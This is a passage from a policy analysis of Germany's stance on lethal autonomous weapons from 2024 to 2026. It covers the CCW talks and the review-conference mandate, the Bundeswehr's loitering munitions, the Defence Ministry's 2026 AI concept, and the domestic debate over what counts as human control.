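From 2024 the experts worked on a rolling text, a draft that their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, characterises a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This core of the definition does not mention learning or self-awareness, the two attributes that Germany had once called indispensable, and it would easily cover the loitering munition that seeks out radars.

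On 5 September 2025 Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states, including Germany (filed with the CCW by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, 2025). The states described the rolling text as unfinished but "a sufficient basis for negotiations". They said they were ready to begin negotiating within the CCW and expected to resolve any outstanding issues during the negotiations. They also praised the text for following the two-tier approach and noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

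For Germany this was a clear advance on 2018, when it was unwilling to press for a treaty mandate. This time France, its closest partner, also joined it. Moyes (2025), in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, counted twelve further NATO members among the signatories and criticised Britain for not signing. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and South Korea did not sign either.

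However, the statement's signatories asked for negotiations on "an instrument" without saying that it should be legally binding. By September 2026, 76 states had supported negotiations on the basis of the text, including a majority of CCW members (70 of 128), according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The project also notes that some of the 76 had never explicitly supported a binding instrument. Germany's signature in 2025 therefore does not prove that it wanted a treaty.

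### The expert report of September 2026

After thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. It characterises LAWS, states that the law of war applies, requires control and human judgement, and sets out measures on risk and accountability. A few delegations had forced substantial changes in the last days. In *Maschine am Abzug*, Rohrbach (2026) mainly blames the United States and Russia, whose delegates attacked even wording that had seemed settled for years.

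Between them, Rohrbach and the Brazilian delegation list these losses:

- the references to ethical standards and to human rights;
- the requirement that a human check targets generated by AI;
- guidance on when a state must review a weapon again, for instance after a software update;
- the references to reliability, predictability and traceability;
- the prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which Brazil considers existing law.

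The United States gave a more innocent explanation for one of these gaps, saying the group had run out of time to agree on reviews of modified weapons. Delegations also disagreed about how much of the two-tier approach remained. France and Spain saw the division between prohibitions and regulations as confirmed, Brazil thought the prohibitions had been diluted, and Cuba listed the two-tier approach as missing. These accounts are compatible if the two-tier structure survived but little remained of the prohibitions.

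Germany assessed the outcome a few days later, at the committee that prepared the review conference. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the German delegate said that Germany would have wished for "certain additional elements" but considered the outcome "an excellent result", given how far apart the positions were. The delegate did not name the missing elements. Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations, and Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central.

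Germany did not comment on the deletion of the ethical reference, even though Maas had based much of his case on human dignity and the reference was the part of the text closest to that argument. Some diplomatic politeness is normal after three years of talks, and a consensus that included Russia and the United States was rare.

Germany was also vaguer than many of its partners about the next step. Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate. Switzerland said its objective was a legally binding instrument. France said the new mandate could be for negotiations, although it would accept less for the sake of consensus. Germany looked forward to "discussing the next mandate" and to deeper work on "a meaningful instrument", and called the CCW "the right place". It did not use the word "negotiations", which it had endorsed a year earlier, or call for a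 binding protocol.

Germany may have held back because it wanted to mediate. It had written a paper with Belgium, France and Singapore on the options for future work, and New Zealand thanked the four countries for setting out a wide range. One option was to continue the existing talks unchanged, which Brazil called unacceptable.

### The review conference of November 2026

Belgium soon gave up its neutrality. In October, it joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing that the CCW negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Germany did not sponsor the proposal. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the responsible committee, then offered a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold,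 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The conference opened on 16 November with Russia blocking the agenda. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, but the final bargaining took place behind closed doors. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the wording changed on the final night. Treaty supporters first gave up the promise of a protocol and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Around two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, states had dropped both phrases and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

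Members had already used this verb in the 2021 mandate, but the experts' task has changed, from "possible measures" in 2021 to "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to the instrument itself. The new mandate is therefore a small step forward. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) likewise describes an agreement that has a target date but was weakened by opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel, and that leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The German news agency dpa, in taz's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026), called it a minimal consensus.

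The second deletion, of "prohibitions and restrictions", was worse for German policy than the first. Experts can draft rules whether their mandate is to negotiate or to elaborate them. But the deleted phrase expressed the two-tier approach, and without it Russia can argue that the group has no instruction to prohibit anything.

It is unconfirmed whether Germany called for a binding protocol that week. It is also unconfirmed whether Germany was among the states counted in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which the campaign published halfway through the conference. Rohrbach wrote on the opening day that Germany had supported binding regulation since the start of the debate. This is a generous description, because Germany spent its first years in the GGE promoting a declaration. It had also left the legal form open in September and did not sponsor the October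 proposal. Germany's record shows that it supported negotiations within the CCW on an instrument with prohibitions and regulations, but not that it was willing to insist on a treaty.

### Whether to stay in the CCW

The best argument for Germany's loyalty to the CCW is that the United States, Russia, China and India all take part and want the talks to stay there. Singapore told the preparatory committee that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building the weapons did not join it. South Africa, which wanted negotiations, also warned against moving them elsewhere, because rival forums could deepen divisions.

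However, some of these states may favour the CCW because they can keep talking there without accepting new rules. In September Russia called it the best possible platform, but in the same statement it saw no convincing case for any new restriction and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. A government with that view loses nothing by talking for another two years. Løvold concluded after the conference that states serious about rules must pursue them elsewhere. Panama had already doubted that more talks without a negotiating mandate were worth the cost, and suggested cutting them to five days if the old mandate continued.

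The options paper that Germany co-wrote mentions a way to weaken the veto without leaving the forum. Article 8 of the convention allows a majority of members to call a conference on a new protocol, and the 70 members that support negotiations would be enough. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the convention in 1980, by consensus. A majority could therefore start negotiations over a veto, but a single state could probably still block the result.

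A treaty outside the CCW would avoid the veto, as the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did. But it would bind only the states that join, and they may later withdraw. Several European states have recently left the mine treaty because of threats from Russia, as ThePrint noted in its report on the talks. A German government that is rearming against Russia has reason to fear rules that would constrain its own forces but not Russia's.

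That fear is justified for the second tier, where limits on targets or mission length could put a German weapon at a disadvantage. It is much less justified for the first. Germany has repeatedly said that it does not want weapons completely outside human control, so it would give up nothing by renouncing them in a treaty with like-minded states, even if Russia and the United States stayed out. The two-tier approach would let Germany agree a prohibition with willing states now and pursue regulation in the CCW when the military powers are ready for it.

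The main drawback of a separate treaty would be diplomatic, since Washington and Moscow might use it as an excuse to abandon the talks in Geneva. But the possibility of such a treaty is also one of the few means of pressure its supporters have. In September Germany set no date or condition after which it would look beyond the CCW, and so gave neither government a reason to expect that it would lose control of the process by blocking a mandate.

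## How Germany's own armed forces may use autonomous weapons

While German diplomats in Geneva sought limits on autonomous weapons, the Bundeswehr moved from refusing such weapons to testing drones that can finish an attack without their operator. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2018, Lieutenant General Ludwig Leinhos, head of the Bundeswehr's Cyber and Information Space Command, said, "We have no intention of procuring [...] autonomous systems." Futurism, a technology news site, reported that Leinhos also wanted Germany to be able to defend itself against foreign autonomous weapons.

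The statement was a weaker commitment than it seemed, because the Ministry of Defence defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that no army was known to have one. The government classed all of the Bundeswehr's weapons as remote-controlled or automated, which left no category for a drone that a person launches and software then steers onto a target.

### The purchase of loitering munitions

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made such drones much more important. Both armies use them in large numbers and jam each other's radio links, so a drone that depends on its operator until impact often misses. Software that can fly the last stretch without the operator solves this problem, but gives the drone some of the autonomy that Germany had said it did not want.

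By early 2026 Germany had announced that it would buy loitering munitions. Members of parliament from the far-right AfD called this remarkable, because earlier coalitions had struggled for almost two decades over whether to give the Bundeswehr armed drones. They asked the government about Helsing and Stark Defence, two German start-ups. In its reply of 1 April, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government called credible deterrence "essential" and included AI-supported loitering munitions among the means of achieving it.

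In November 2026 the Bundeswehr began tactical trials. *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen* (Wiegold, 2026) shows Helsing's HX-2 before a launch in Lithuania on 22 November, during an exercise of the German armoured brigade there. A person supervises the process by which the Bundeswehr's loitering munition finds and is assigned its target, but the software carries out much of that process and the operator only confirms its steps. If the enemy jams the link, the drone can continue its final approach alone. It therefore has more human involvement than the Harpy but less than a remote-controlled drone.

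### The rules of April 2026

In its April reply, the government distinguished three kinds of weapon: those with automated functions, those with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It rejects only fully autonomous weapons and seeks an international ban on them. It wants international rules for weapons with autonomous functions under human control.

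The middle category is the main change from 2018, and it includes the new drones. The government also renewed the 2018 pledge, which the 2025 coalition agreement had dropped. It again rejected weapons removed from human *Verfügungsgewalt* (power of disposal), and it used the word *Verbot* (ban), which is clearer than *Ächtung*.

Eight days later the Ministry of Defence (BMVg) put its AI concept into force. According to Fersen's *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* (2026), the ministry kept the concept classified for four months and published a largely similar version in August. The central rule in the BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) is that human control is not the same as human interaction. People should take part in selecting and engaging targets "whenever possible", but not every use of a weapon requires their involvement. The amount of interaction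 needed depends on the situation, and may be less in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

The ministry then lists the conditions under which Germany and France consider human control assured. People must:

- have suitable training and understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings influence it;
- be able to assess and observe its reliability, and secure that reliability through testing and certification;
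- set and validate the rules for its use;
- define a precise mission, including its objective, the types of target, its duration and the area;
- review the weapon's legality under Article 36;
- take responsibility for the decision to use it and for any violations of the law of war;
- keep it within a responsible chain of command.

This is the closest Germany has come to the definition of control that Dahlmann and Dickow requested in 2019. Most of the conditions apply before launch. Dahlmann and Dickow considered the ability to call off an attack part of meaningful control, but the list, which is not exhaustive, does not include it. An officer could therefore meet every listed condition and still be unable to stop the weapon after launch.

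The ministry wants to update the AI in weapons frequently, even during missions, once staff have validated the new version. But it ties the Article 36 review to a weapon's introduction into the Bundeswehr. Unless lawyers repeat the review, an update could change how a weapon recognises targets after they have approved it.

The concept also contains the ministry's definition of LAWS, agreed with the Foreign Office. The definition has hardly changed since 2014, and Fersen asks which existing or planned device would meet all its conditions. The two ministries have kept a much narrower definition at home than the one in the rolling text, which Germany accepted in Geneva as a basis for negotiations.

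European law adds little to the limits on the Bundeswehr's weapons, because the EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Those limits come mainly from the law of war, the constitution and the ministry's own rules.

### A lost data link and a swarm

A member of parliament asked the Bundestag's research service when human involvement in an attack counts as effective and legally sufficient control. The service completed its paper, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), on 6 November. The paper gives its authors' legal analysis, not the Bundestag's position.

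Its conclusion, which Wiegold quotes, is fairly permissive. Autonomous functions are not unlawful in themselves. The law of war requires that an attack distinguish fighters from civilians, keep harm proportionate and follow suitable precautions, whether a human or a machine decides on it. The law does not prescribe which decisions a human must take part in. How much human intervention is needed depends mainly on what the particular weapon can do.

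The researchers discuss five criteria that experts have proposed for effective control: understanding of the system, predictability, supervision, effective means of intervention and attribution of responsibility. They also treat two situations separately, a weapon without a continuous data link and a swarm of drones. No treaty lays down the criteria, but applying them shows where control becomes difficult:

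| Criterion | Weapon that has lost its data link | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Possible before launch; afterwards the operator does not know what the sensors detect | Harder, because each drone reacts to the others |
| Predictability | Essential, because it has to make up for the missing supervision | Tests of single drones are not enough |
| Supervision | None | Possible for the swarm as a whole, hardly for each attack |
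| Effective intervention | None, apart from limits programmed in advance | An order to stop every drone may work; a veto on a single target may come too late |
| Responsibility | Lies with whoever ordered the launch, since jamming is foreseeable | Lies with the commander, but fault is harder to prove |

The paper reports strict conditions for a weapon that acts alone after losing its communication link. It should attack only a specific target that people identified beforehand, not anything that fits a general profile. It may act alone only within an extremely small area and for an extremely short time, and must switch itself off or return safely when it reaches either limit. Its behaviour must remain predictable if a sensor fails. Commanders must also be able to predict with sufficient certainty what will happen in the area and establish in advance that the attack will probably comply with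 the law. Many partially autonomous weapons avoid the problem because they crash or destroy themselves when the link breaks.

Press reports drew opposite conclusions from this. *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei Bundeswehr-Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) emphasised considerable legal questions about the Bundeswehr's drones. Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich told Wiegold, his podcast co-host, that the paper makes clear the drones raise no control problem if soldiers use them correctly.

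Sauer is right about a drone that loses its link after an operator has approved a particular tank, because the human has made the important choice and the drone has only seconds left to fly. The conclusion would not hold for a drone that loses its link while still searching and then chooses a target itself. The ministry's rules require people to specify "types of target", whereas the paper reports a stricter demand for one specific target. A drone ordered to attack any radar station in a certain area for an hour could meet the ministry's condition but would fail the stricter one.

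A swarm is harder to control even when every link works. If fifty drones each find a target within a minute, one operator can approve the attack as a whole but cannot seriously examine fifty targets. The ministry is also interested in "Mosaic Warfare", in which commanders combine many small, networked units as needed to overwhelm the enemy. This may make control more difficult, because nobody may have tested a combination that commanders put together during a battle.

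The AfD assumed that significant human control over swarms would become impossible, and asked whether requiring it would weaken German defences against them. The government replied that there was no such danger because the Bundeswehr always uses AI within the law and its rules of engagement, but it did not explain how a person would control a swarm. When asked who is responsible if a software error leads an autonomous system to attack civilians, the government said it could assess this only in a specific case. That answer is legally defensible, but it gives a commander little guidance on what to check before launching a weapon.

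### Attacks without human interaction

The investigative newsroom CORRECTIV asked the Ministry of Defence what the concept means in practice. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026), published on 23 September, reports the results. The ministry confirmed that weapons may act on their own in certain circumstances and gave two examples. A ship's defences, once released by a human, could engage incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves. A weapon could also lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions without further human interaction, to rescue isolated soldiers.

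A ministry spokeswoman said that the decision to use military force remains with humans. She did not specify which steps of an attack, from finding a target to striking it, a human must decide, and said the ministry could not define human control in general terms.

The ship example is largely uncontroversial when the targets are missiles, since a crew cannot assess each one in time. Attack boats are different because they may carry people, and a boat approaching quickly could belong to fishermen or refugees. The ministry's example is set on the open sea, far from civilians, which makes such mistakes less likely but does not rule them out.

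Suppressive fire goes further because it is directed at people. If soldiers mark the positions beforehand, the autonomy adds little, because the weapon works much like artillery firing at fixed coordinates. If the weapon locates the positions itself, it would have to recognise civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, all of whom the law of war protects. It is unclear from Eckert's report of the example which of these the ministry has in mind.

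Eckert cites a 2020 government reply to the Left Party as evidence that policy has changed. At that time the government wanted a human to decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon "as such", including the limits and conditions of that use, and wanted the decision to use lethal force to remain with humans. The 2026 position differs less than it first appears, because a decision about the use "as such" could already mean approving a mission rather than every shot. However, the ministry now states this openly and gives an example in which people are the likely targets.

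Eckert also reports that Germany sought more latitude in the Geneva talks, arguing that permanent, direct human control is not necessary. This matches the AI concept, in which the ministry says it wants all CCW members to adopt the parameters for control that it has worked out with France. It is also compatible with the two-tier approach, which would regulate such weapons without banning them. But it means Germany was seeking rules that would leave room for its own plans.

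### The domestic dispute

The government makes three main arguments. First, the law of war applies to every weapon, so a separate requirement for human interaction is unnecessary if the attack is lawful. Second, some attacks arrive too quickly for people to respond to each one. Third, people can exercise control before launch through tests, training and limits on the mission. The ministry adds that opponents may let machines make decisions about attacks, which would increase the danger to German soldiers.

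The first argument is the weakest. The law of war already applied in 2018, yet the government told parliament that year that minimum standards of effective human control were central to the talks in Geneva. The law also requires judgements about proportionality and precaution, and the Bundestag's researchers write that autonomous weapons reach their limits when these judgements become complex. The argument from speed is strong only for defence against fast attacks. It does not justify letting a drone search for soldiers on its own for an hour. Control before launch can be enough where little will change before the strike, so this argument is better for short missions at sea than for long ones in a town.

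In July 2026, a month before the ministry published the concept, Sauer and his colleague Vanessa Vohs welcomed it under the title "Bye bye, human in the loop". According to Fersen, they considered it up to date. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU, also supports a clear national position. It argued that without one, Germany had less influence in the CCW and found it harder to set standards with allies and address well-founded public concerns.

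Critics accept that Germany now has a position, but find too few limits in it. Fersen mainly objects that someone who defines a mission decides only on categories of target, not on the individual whom the weapon finds and attacks. Christoph Marischka of the anti-militarist research group IMI sees no guardrails or clear restrictions in the concept. He exaggerates, since the ministry requires limits on time, area and target type. But the ministry sets no maximum for any of them, and it wants to consider changes in "normative preferences" during crises and conflicts. That phrase is vague enough to cover a loosening of ethical standards in wartime.

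The criticism also comes from within the governing coalition. In December, Ralf Stegner, an SPD member of parliament, called for clearer rules on the Bundeswehr's use of autonomous weapons, referring to the AI concept (*Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen*, 2026). The Left Party had already put forward a motion for the Bundestag's session on 12 November, asking the government to work for a legally binding ban and regulation of autonomous weapons (Bundestag, *Linke fordert Verbot und Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme*, 2026). In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, Marxsen (2026) argues on legal grounds for international rules and notes that states still need to specify what human control means.

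In June, Armin Papperger, chief executive of the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, favoured a ban on letting AI decide on the use of weapons, according to Tageblatt's *Rheinmetall-Chef ist für Verbot von KI-Waffeneinsatz* (2026). This is notable because Rheinmetall has an interest in autonomous systems, although a worldwide ban would also bind its competitors.

### Whether the policy breaks the pledges

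The HX-2 does not conflict with the wording of Germany's commitments. The pledges of 2018 and 2021 are satisfied if a person decides where, when and against what to send a weapon, and the 2025 agreement contains no test. Leinhos's statement also holds if read literally, because the HX-2 is not autonomous under the ministry's definition.

The 2013 pledge is harder to meet, because the ministry can claim to respect it only if approving a mission counts as the decision to use force. The same applies to the government's July 2018 declaration on force against persons. Suppressive fire at soldiers that the weapon located by itself would be hard to reconcile with either.

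The policy also departs from what politicians led people to expect. When Maas called for effective human control over all lethal weapons, few listeners would have expected that to allow a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. The Bundeswehr (2026) still tells the public that people will make the important decisions and AI will support them. This is accurate only if choosing an individual target doesn't count as an important decision.

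The government could remove much of this tension without giving up its air defences or the HX-2. It could adopt the paper's conditions for a lost link, limit the duration and area of missions, and require a person to confirm any target likely to include people. The HX-2 would meet the last condition as long as operators continue to approve its targets. The ministry would have to give up suppressive fire at positions chosen by a machine, and a ship's crew would have to confirm an attack on a manned boat.
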